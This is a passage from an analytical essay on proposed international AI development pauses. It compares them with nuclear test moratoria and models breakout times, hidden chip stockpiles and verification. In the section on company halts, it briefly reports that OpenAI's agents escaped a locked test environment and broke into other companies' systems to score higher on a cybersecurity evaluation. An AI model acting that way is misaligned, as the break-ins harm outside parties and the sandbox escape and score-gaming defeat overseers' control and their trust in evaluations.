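The nuclear testing halts of the 1990s came closer to the usual form. The Soviet Union declared a moratorium in October 1991, which Russia continued. France followed in April 1992 and the United States that autumn. Britain had to stop too, because it tested in Nevada. Negotiations on a comprehensive test ban opened in Geneva in January 1994.

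China never joined the moratorium and carried out seven tests between October 1993 and July 1996. France left it openly in June 1995, when President Jacques Chirac announced a final series of tests, and conducted six between that September and January 1996. Both countries used the tests to complete work on warheads before a ban ended testing, and France also wanted data for the computer simulations that would replace it.

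The other parties did not match these advances or abandon the talks, although the argument implies that they would. President Bill Clinton ordered preparations for possible tests after China's first explosion but kept the American moratorium in place. France faced protests and consumer boycotts, and Japan suspended most of its grant aid to China. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and China and France both signed that day, although it has never entered into force.

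Several conditions differed from those of 1961. The United States had conducted more than a thousand tests and China fewer than fifty, so a handful of Chinese explosions did not threaten the American position. Instruments could detect tests of that size promptly, and neither China nor France tried to hide them. Both countries wanted particular data and were prepared to stop once they had it. Their tests may even have made the treaty easier for them to accept.

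The United States also partly addressed Kennedy's fear that scientists would leave the laboratories during a halt by funding a large programme of computer simulation and experiments without nuclear explosions. The programme gave weapons scientists work to do and maintained confidence in existing warheads. The other parties knew about this permitted advance, and it made the moratorium easier to sustain at home.

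Together with the pauses in Iran and North Korea and the moratorium of 1958–61, these two make nine cases, if the halts of the 1990s count as one case rather than one per country. The number of failures is also uncertain, because it depends on whether permitted work counts as an advance, and because an undiscovered advance would be recorded as a success. Six of the nine cases come from Iran and North Korea, so the cases are not independent and cannot be used to estimate how often parties to a pause advance.

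## What the proposed AI pauses would freeze and leave free

As of December 2026, no agreement between states pauses AI training or limits its scale. The United States and China have begun talking about AI safety, and two American companies have halted or delayed some of their own training. Several groups have published plans for longer pauses. Like the nuclear pauses, these plans all leave some useful work free, but they differ on which work.

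### Talks between Washington and Beijing

President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026. Stan (2026) wrote in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that they discussed AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that their governments held a first AI dialogue in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

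The second summit took place in Washington on 25 September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Accounts of the other result differ. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the governments had agreed to create a channel between them, but *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reported that they had agreed only to discuss a way of notifying each other of AI incidents. The American trade representative said there were "no specific new AI developments". Trump intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay "under human control".

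At the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition. The American government said both leaders believed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work.

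None of this would stop a training run. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, so it was still trying to hold back China's programme during the talks.

### A ban on large training runs

The strictest detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers fear that AI much more capable than people would escape control and cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that nearly every other country would eventually join.

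The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. Some models that were already public in 2025 took more compute to train than the upper limit allows. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so training it again from scratch would be prohibited.

The draft also restricts research into better algorithms for general AI, because the compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued for four years, a training run at the 10²⁴ limit would produce a model that takes 81 times as much compute to train today. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. The draft separately restricts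 research that would make violations harder to detect.

Companies could keep running their existing models and develop narrow systems, such as self-driving cars. Chip factories could stay open, but the coalition would track their output. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips, and the United States and China would also each check compliance by their own means.

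The halt has no end date and could last for decades. One condition for ending it is that researchers have a record of several years' success in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

Scher and colleagues discuss the objection that leaving the chips in place makes breakout time too short. If countries dismantled their chips and chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft agreement keeps both so that people can continue using current AI, and it relies on inspection and enforcement to stop a breakout. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist.

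### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) presents its recommendations as a scenario called Plan A. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, about ten years later than the authors otherwise expect.

In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two countries first declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world then stops new training runs while they negotiate, though existing models keep running. After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency", in which the leading companies publish their algorithms and provide access to their models. The plan advises against publishing the model weights, partly because a secret project could use them. The halt from 2035 to 2040 comes later in the scenario.

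Each government would audit the other's declared sites. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips under audit. As insurance, each country would put its new data centres where the other could easily destroy them, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada.

Plan A treats chips and research very differently from the MIRI draft. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that under the plan, the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. Researchers could keep inventing algorithms as long as they published them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use.

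The authors allow this growth because they doubt that any treaty will last, citing the collapse of the START agreements on American and Russian nuclear arms after thirty years. If a deal will collapse anyway, they would rather use the time to study more capable models under supervision than restart the race later knowing no more about how to control them. They still consider a longer halt like MIRI's, which they call Plan S, a serious alternative. They say the choice depends on how stable a deal would be and how much the more capable models would help with safety.

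### Slowing down without a pause

The best-known call for a pause predates both plans. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 (then OpenAI's newest model) for at least six months, but no leading company did.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a more cautious statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case it became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement refers to an international effort "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*), but it does not stop any work or set a date.

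Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants companies to slow down but opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that capabilities should advance slowly enough for work on preventing harm to keep up. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

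The sequel instead outlines an American law with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing, and give resident evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The fifth element is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its future models. This is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement.

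Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that calls for new restrictions on AI development are growing in Washington, but that states have led AI regulation so far. Anthropic CEO Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, but neither federal nor state law could stop a training run in China.

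### The companies' own halts

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman later said that developers might have to pace AI progress to give society time to adapt.

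On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay did not follow an incident and was meant to improve alignment and the protection of model weights. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related projects. Lotz reported that Anthropic will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period.

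Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay covers only pretraining, and the rest of Anthropic's research continues (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026). In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland modelled the delay for the AI Futures Project and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept applying it to new models. In Lifland's model, it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by about two months.

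These forecasts are uncertain, but the ranking makes sense because researchers can still develop better methods for the next run and get more out of existing models while pretraining is on hold. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly.

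### Where permitted advances could occur

| Activity | MIRI draft | Plan A | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's own measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building chips | Continues, with tracking | Expands greatly | No limit at home | No limit |
| Algorithm research | Banned if it advances general AI | Allowed if published, though the consortium can ban use | Allowed, but the newest model cannot help during the wait | Continues |
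| Internal use of existing models | Allowed, except for banned research | Allowed, short of a rapid, AI-driven acceleration | Allowed, apart from the newest model's wait | Allowed, with a 14-day wait for new models |
| Safety research | Allowed within the training limits | Encouraged, with growing compute | Allowed at once | Gains more than 100 staff |

Chips that a country installs during a pause would be a permitted advance, like Iran's plant at Isfahan. This problem is greatest under Plan A because computing power grows ten-thousandfold in ten years. The MIRI draft has a milder form of the same problem, since inspectors can track where the chips are but the stock keeps growing.

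Forethought would instead start by freezing chip and factory construction and letting software improve slowly. Its main argument is that governments could always add chips later but would find it very hard to destroy data centres that had become valuable. The drawback is that algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Forethought also accepts that progress through more computing power is probably safer than progress through new software, and is unsure which approach is better overall. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan favoured a similar variant and guessed that restricting the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

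Publishing all research prevents one side from gaining a secret lead in algorithms, but it also gives everyone a growing collection of techniques that the consortium has banned. Forethought warns that a defector could put them all to use almost at once. The MIRI draft is meant to prevent such a collection from forming. That requires governments to police the work of perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of skilled researchers, which is far more intrusive than watching data centres.

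Internal use is probably the most urgent gap because existing models already help build better ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before AI could automate much of AI research, because after that, governments would have to control how companies run their models as well as how they train them. Their draft has no such controls apart from the ban on the research itself, so it may already need stricter terms than it had in 2025.

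A limit on the compute that companies spend on research would narrow this gap. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, gives the example of requiring companies to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research. Unlike a waiting period, such a cap would also restrict research that relied on older models. However, a company that decided to break the cap would still have the chips that serve customers and could use them for research.

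Every plan leaves room for safety research, which is hard to separate from capabilities research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better research assistant. Kennedy worried about keeping scientists on standby during a halt. AI companies would find this easier because they could employ theirs on alignment. The staff Anthropic moved came from capabilities teams and could return as quickly as they left.

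### The leader and the laggard

In 1958 Eisenhower's science adviser thought a nuclear test halt would favour whoever was ahead. Whether an AI pause would do the same depends on its terms. A bare freeze on training would keep the side with better models and more chips in front, whereas Plan A would narrow the American lead. Forethought estimates that the American share of the world's computing power would fall from 80 per cent before the deal to 35 per cent by 2040, while the Chinese share would rise from 8 to 20 per cent. China would also have access to every published algorithm. If the deal then collapsed into a race, China would be in a much stronger position than it is today.

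In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that this is why the plan will struggle politically. Washington is most likely to reject the concessions that would attract Beijing, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Better inspection would not solve this, because the dispute is over what each side would hold if both complied. The objection is weaker if both governments come to fear losing control of AI more than they fear each other, as Plan A and the MIRI draft assume they will.

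A slowdown in one country leaves others free to catch up. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could gain only about six months by pausing alone. To address this, Amodei would keep export controls in place. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also backs three bills meant to restrain China. Kokotajlo thinks slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because much Chinese progress builds on American work. That could hold while China is catching up, but the effect would be weaker once a Chinese company has caught up and can advance on its own.

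Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This would be a one-sided negotiation pause, and China could gain from prolonging the talks even if it did not want a deal. American negotiators would have perhaps 6 to 12 months before the United States lost its lead, and they would have to judge China's intentions well before then.

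## How long a breakout from an AI pause would take

Published estimates of how long a country would need to break out of an AI pause range from a few months to more than a decade, mainly because they measure different things. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how soon a follower would overtake a leader that paused with a six-month lead. The AI Futures Project asks how soon a hidden project with roughly one per cent of the world's AI chips could build superintelligence.

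### What differs from uranium

Governments agreed on the endpoint of an Iranian breakout, and inspectors measured the uranium and counted the centrifuges, but nobody has agreed on an endpoint for AI. It might be a model better than the other side's best, a model that can do AI research without human help, a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, or superintelligence. These could be years apart, so an estimate of breakout time means little unless its author specifies the endpoint.

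AI progress can also speed up further progress, because better models can help researchers write code, run experiments, and design and train the next model. Uranium gets easier to enrich as its enrichment level rises, but enriched uranium doesn't help anyone build centrifuges.

Iran had to build centrifuges before it could enrich uranium, while chips that can train AI are already in use around the world. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, estimates that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The remaining one per cent is still a great many chips. Some chips have also got past export controls. Epoch AI describes an American indictment that accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on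 to China.

Algorithms spread more easily than chips. They spread through papers, staff who change jobs, and, indirectly, distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company that learns of a more efficient training method can use it on the chips it already has, whereas North Korea needed years to turn the centrifuge technology it got from A. Q. Khan into a working plant.

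### A pause set by breakout time

Shortly before President Trump met Xi in Washington in September 2026, a proposal appeared that would apply the logic of the 2015 Iran agreement to AI. It would cap permitted models so that a skilled, well-funded team starting from the best one would need at least two to three years to reach a dangerous model, meaning one that can improve itself without human help or enable a biological attack. The author would be content with one year, but asks for more because an estimate of three years could easily turn out to be one.

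This is a better way to set a ceiling than asking only whether the permitted models are themselves dangerous. If progress speeds up, a developer whose harmless model is 80 per cent of the way to a dangerous one may need very little time to build the dangerous one.

The figure of two to three years is harder to defend. The author believes that at their current pace the leading companies are only one to two years from self-improving AI, and that the best models with freely downloadable weights are six to eight months behind theirs. The author would have at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models destroyed, but the downloadable models would survive, so this could set everyone back by eight months at most. Adding six to eight months to one to two years gives 18 to 32 months at a leading company's pace. The staff who trained the destroyed models would probably also redo the work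 faster than the first time.

The rest of the time would have to come from limits on chips. The author suggests that a ceiling at GPT-6 with a given number of chips might leave the same breakout time as a lower ceiling with twice as many. Chip limits add more time if the pace of research depends heavily on compute. In Gan's model, four times as much research compute only doubles the pace. On that assumption, halving a violator's pace would require removing three-quarters of the chips it could gather, including those that companies use to serve customers.

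The ceiling would also move as algorithms improved. If someone published a method that made training much more efficient, the authority running the pause could keep breakout time from shrinking by ordering companies to delete their strongest permitted model and return to an earlier one. But a company would have to destroy a valuable product because of somebody else's discovery, and it would surely dispute the estimate behind the order. Estimates of Iran's breakout time in 2015 ranged from one month to three, even though inspectors had measured the inputs.

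The ceiling also depends on which capabilities count as dangerous. AI that can improve itself and AI that can help with a biological attack may be at very different distances from today's models, and the ceiling has to allow for whichever is nearer. The author's estimate of one to two years covers only self-improvement.

### How a follower catches a halted leader

In Gan's model, the follower closes the gap in two ways. Its own research reduces it by a fixed amount each month. The follower also learns what the leader has already discovered, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so it slows as the follower catches up.

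Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks each month by the follower's own research plus that share of the remaining gap. Solving for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time in months:

T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

Here *G* is the capability gap when the leader halts, *a* is the capability the follower's own research adds each month, δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, and ln is the natural logarithm.

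Suppose the gap is 100 points, diffusion closes 13 per cent of the remaining gap each month, and the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month. The follower gains 16.4 points a month at the start, but diffusion contributes less as the gap shrinks. When the gap is 50 points, diffusion adds only 6.5 points a month and the follower gains fewer than 10 in total. It catches up after about 12 months. If all 16.4 points came from its own research, its pace would stay constant and it would catch up in about six months.

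A leader that halts can therefore stay ahead for longer than the length of its lead, provided the follower has been relying on the leader's discoveries. In the base case, the lead is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months. Gan took both figures from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives them as judgements. When fitted to these figures, the full model implies that diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured this share directly, and the estimate is sensitive to the assumed lead. With a 12-month catch-up time, the simple formula implies a share of 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month lead.

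If the share is that high, stopping leaks delays the follower more than restricting chips does. In the full model, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months.

### Why the time shrinks during a pause

In the simple formula, the follower's own research proceeds at a constant rate. In the full model, that research speeds up because installed compute doubles every six months. Research capacity grows less than proportionally with compute, so it doubles only once a year.

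A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips, so the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. It would fall faster if diffusion, which accounts for most of the early progress, also grew with compute. A government that judged its safety by comparing the two countries' best models would miss this decline, because the gap between those models doesn't change during the pause.

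The same growth also shortens the leader's path. Gan's path runs from the Automated Coder, a model that can do machine-learning engineering without people, to a model that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to complete it, with the second half taking only about three months because each model speeds up research on the next. The leader would need 6.5 months if it broke out two years into a pause, and 3.6 months if it waited until the end of a 36-month pause. The longer the pause lasts, therefore, the less time the follower also has to respond if the leader breaks out.

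### How much detection deters

Gan then asks when two governments would agree to a pause and keep to it. Each can pause or advance, and the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

These numbers come from assumptions about what governments want. Survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the future is worth another 4, which they expect to share equally unless one advances secretly and the other doesn't respond. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Development subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a value of 3, less 0.2, which gives 2.5. If one advances and the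 other doesn't respond, the one that advances has an 80 per cent chance of keeping the full 5, less 0.8, which gives 3.2.

If a government discovers the other's secret advance in time, it restarts its own programme, both race, and each gets 1.0. Let *q* be the chance of timely discovery. A secret advance yields 3.2 × (1 − *q*) + 1.0 × *q* on average, while complying yields 2.5. The two are equal when *q* is 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 per cent. Any higher chance of discovery makes compliance the better choice.

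With a 12-month window, inspectors could meet this low standard even if they took 31 months on average to find a secret programme, since they would sometimes find it sooner. But a government that tried to break out anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. The arrangement works only on a government that calculates as Gan assumes. One that overrated its ability to hide, or valued control more highly, might not be deterred, and the other side would then have little protection.

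Catching nine out of ten secret advances would take about six times as much monitoring. At Gan's baseline price, that would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

Deterrence also requires that a government that discovers an advance would restart its own development. With these payoffs it would, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But the payoffs are based on lower risks of catastrophe than the scenario Gan uses for the rest of the model, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader that believed the risk was this high would rather be overtaken than race, and a rival that knew this would have no reason to fear discovery. With these higher risks, the threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research has made a race safer.

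### When the agreement stops paying

Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race to each of them. At Gan's assumed price of monitoring, this gain covers enough monitoring to deter a secret advance if the response window is at least 6.89 months. A shorter window requires more frequent findings, and so more monitoring than the countries are willing to buy.

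The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, inspectors could still deter an advance, but both governments would be better off abandoning the agreement than paying for inspections. At month 24, for example, the pause would be worth 0.70 to each government after monitoring costs, compared with 1.0 for the race.

| Change to the base case | Last month in which the agreement pays |
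|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower's own research runs at 27 per cent of the leader's speed, up from 13 | 8.0 |
| Follower's own research runs at 42 per cent of the leader's speed | 2.5 |
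| Follower is six months behind but has equal compute and no diffusion | Never |
| Rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Rivals are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

The cost of monitoring has the largest effect, and nobody knows what it would be. Any delay in restarting shortens the response window by the same amount, and the base case assumes no delay. A leader that had reassigned its researchers and filled its data centres with customers' work would probably need at least a month or two to restart.

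A breakout takes less time when the rivals start closer together. In the rows where the follower's own research is faster, the follower relies less on diffusion, so it doesn't slow down as it approaches the halted leader. If the two start equal, any secret advance immediately puts one ahead, and the outcome depends on how large a lead it needs before the other can no longer respond. With equal compute and a six-month lag, the follower would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the base case.

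Shared safety research helps by making the pause more valuable. Gan assumes that the follower matches the leader's safety work while both comply, and that this lowers the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 per cent. Each country then has more to lose from cheating and is willing to pay more for inspection, which adds six to seven months. The benefit disappears if checking the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

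All of these dates are illustrative. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without evidence for their values, and describes the results as conditional on the inputs. The game covers a single round of decisions, in which inspectors never raise a false alarm and a country that starts cheating cannot stop. With the scenario's own risks of catastrophe, cooperation ends at month 10.4 instead of month 18.9. If the risk from unrestrained development is 25 per cent instead of 75, the agreement lasts barely more than a day, because a pause then offers too little benefit to justify inspection. The finding that the time available shrinks as compute grows is much more reliable than any of the dates.

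In the base case, the leader still finishes first, even if the follower starts a secret programme on the first day of a 36-month pause and nobody discovers it. The follower overtakes the leader after a year, but then it has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's speed. The leader restarts on schedule and reaches the last milestone at month 39.6. The breakout therefore matters only if the follower can use its temporary lead, perhaps to sabotage the leader's programme or gain a military advantage. Gan does not model how it would do so.

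### Plan A's hidden project

Plan A assumes that inspectors audit nearly all chips, so a violator would have to use chips it had hidden beforehand. The AI Futures Project estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence (80 per cent confidence interval, quoted in *Additional research for Plan A*). The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.75 per cent of the roughly 200 million that exist worldwide at the start of 2029 in the scenario. This does not account for the chance that the United States would detect the project later.

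Astral Codex Ten reports that a project with 1.5 per cent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage. Gan's estimate of 12 months is more consistent with this than it looks. In Gan's base case, the follower's own research is as slow as if it had 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. It catches up in a year only because the leader has stopped advancing and the leader's discoveries provide most of the progress the follower needs.

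Beyond that frontier, the project would have to advance on its own. If its chips multiplied as fast as everyone else's, it would reach the model that surpasses human scientists after about four years, according to Gan's equations. If it could add no chips, it would need about 20 years. Plan A's estimate falls between the two, which is reasonable for a project that gets few new chips but can read everyone else's published algorithms. A hidden stock of chips is therefore much less dangerous if inspectors can keep it from growing.

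Chips also age. The Institute for Progress found that earlier generations were used to train frontier models for roughly four years, so a hidden project expected to last a decade would have to replace its chips or keep using old ones. It might well keep using them, since companies usually retire chips because better ones are available, and a hidden project would be unable to get better ones.

Several readers thought the estimate too optimistic. One asked why a hidden project would need more than ten years for work that the leading companies could otherwise finish in about one. An author of the plan replied that the project would have several hundred times less compute. If pace rises only with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, such a project would be about 20 times slower at the same capability, so a gap between one year and more than ten is plausible.

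Another reader pointed out that 1.5 million H100s might perform more calculations per second than a million human brains. If so, the hidden project would have enough hardware for superintelligence and lack only the right algorithm. The author answered that algorithms spread to hidden projects but compute doesn't, which is why Plan A holds back progress in algorithms and lets compute grow. The reader then asked what would stop a hidden project from rediscovering the algorithms that everyone else had agreed to avoid. Audits of declared chips can't stop this, but testing new algorithms also takes compute, so a small project would rediscover them slowly.

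That defence fails if someone finds a method that needs very little compute. One critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, thought researchers would probably discover and publish such a method. Another commenter estimated that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms helps only at large scale, which would leave small projects little to gain. Neither had strong evidence. A critic on the AI Futures Project's blog expects new kinds of hardware to make computing vastly cheaper in the 2030s. That is speculative, but if it happened, any pause that relies on counting chips would fail.

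Plan A gives a hidden project less than a 10 per cent chance of success in its scenario and concludes that China would not find it worth trying. A reader objected that China would gain either way, because the deal would slow America down. This is a better reason for China to sign the deal than to cheat on it, since China would also get the slowdown by complying. A secret project would add only a small chance of victory, and it could end the deal if the United States discovered it.

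The authors admit that they disagreed about hidden projects and remain uncertain. One of them has since put the overall chance that a hidden project overtakes the deal, or forces the others to respond, at about 20 per cent. The same author sees a greater danger in the deal breaking down or seriously weakening, which a colleague gives about a 50 per cent chance of happening within ten years. A collapse would free the declared chips, and the countries that owned them could then advance at the speeds Gan calculates for a leader late in a pause.

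A deal's start date also matters. In the scenario, Plan A begins about a year before AI can automate coding. One author says hidden projects would be much more worrying if Plan A began after that point, because a violator would already have a model that could do much of the research.

### How realistic the inputs are

Gan's assumption that compute doubles every six months has some support. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that the compute used to train frontier models grew at roughly that rate over the previous decade. But Gan applies the rate to all installed chips, during a pause in which companies have less reason to buy them. Even Plan A, which encourages construction, would not sustain that rate. Its hundredfold growth from 2030 to 2033 means a doubling every five to six months, but the next hundredfold takes until 2040, or a doubling about once a year.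 With slower growth, the response window would shrink more slowly than Gan calculates, and it would hardly shrink at all if governments froze the number of chips, as Forethought prefers.

Progress in algorithms, however, could shorten a breakout, and Gan's model has no separate term for it. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year. If that continued while the number of chips grew fourfold a year, the effective supply of compute would grow twelvefold a year, doubling every three to four months. That is close to Gan's variant in which compute doubles every three months and the agreement stops being worthwhile after 10.9 months. A pause that included an enforceable ban on algorithm research would avoid this. Astral Codex Ten warns that in the longer run, training a dangerous model might take only the hardware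 found in a university, and that no agreement between two governments could then rule out hidden projects.

Recent estimates of the American lead suggest that six months is a reasonable figure. Recorded Future (2025) put Chinese models three to six months behind American ones in May 2025. In November 2026, Amodei put the lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. However, outsiders can compare only released models, so a company using a much stronger model internally would have a longer lead than they could see.

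The 81 per cent share for diffusion is much less certain. According to the September proposal, Chinese companies depend heavily on distillation, which can quickly and cheaply bring a developer to within a generation or two of the best models. This fits Gan's model of diffusion, because distillation helps most when the copied model is far ahead and cannot by itself take a developer past it. But it doesn't show how much of China's progress comes from copying.

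A pause would also change how much followers could copy from the leading developers. If American companies kept selling access to their existing models, Chinese developers could keep distilling them. AI companies have shared less about their research since OpenAI published the details of GPT-3 in 2020, and Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* urges them to be open again. Plan A would require this openness, which would help a follower catch up sooner.

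The follower's own research is probably the least realistic input if the follower is China as a whole. Forethought's figures for Plan A give the United States 80 per cent of the world's computing power before a deal and China 8 per cent, a tenth as much. Anthropic also describes the democracies' lead in compute as substantial. But even a tenth is far more than the 1.7 per cent that Gan's base case implies. With Gan's assumption about returns to compute, China's research would run at about 32 per cent of American speed, and the agreement would stop being worthwhile between month 2.5 and month 8.

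The leader might not finish first. At 32 per cent of American speed, an undetected Chinese programme that started with the pause would reach the last milestone in about 35 months, even without copying anything. The United States would not yet have restarted. The base case therefore describes a small hidden project better than it describes China's whole AI industry. China could use the whole industry only if it broke out openly or if inspectors failed to notice what most of its data centres were doing.

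The payoffs also depend on what governments want from AI. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence. If that is right, Gan's model overstates China's motive to cheat, since four-fifths of what China stands to win in the model is control over the future. But Chan was describing China while it is behind in the race, and its leaders might value artificial general intelligence more if a pause gave them a chance to build it first.

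## Verification: seeing an advance in time to answer it

Better instruments can help governments detect an advance sooner, but they also have to agree on what the evidence means, and each has to decide how much doubt it can accept. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a full test ban needed, so underground testing stayed legal.

### Evidence, judgement and acceptable doubt

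Verification begins with monitoring, the collection of evidence by inspectors, satellites, seismographs and other means. Somebody must then judge whether the evidence shows a breach. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the convention banning chemical weapons, experts report what they find and governments make the final decision, according to NDU Press (2018). SIPRI's *Technology and politics* argues that a satellite photograph or seismograph trace can at best identify suspicious activity, and that political distrust always affects the judgement that follows.

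Whether verification is adequate is a separate question, which depends on how much doubt a party will accept and still keep to the agreement. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) cites the treaty banning biological weapons, which the US Senate ratified even though compliance would be hard to verify.

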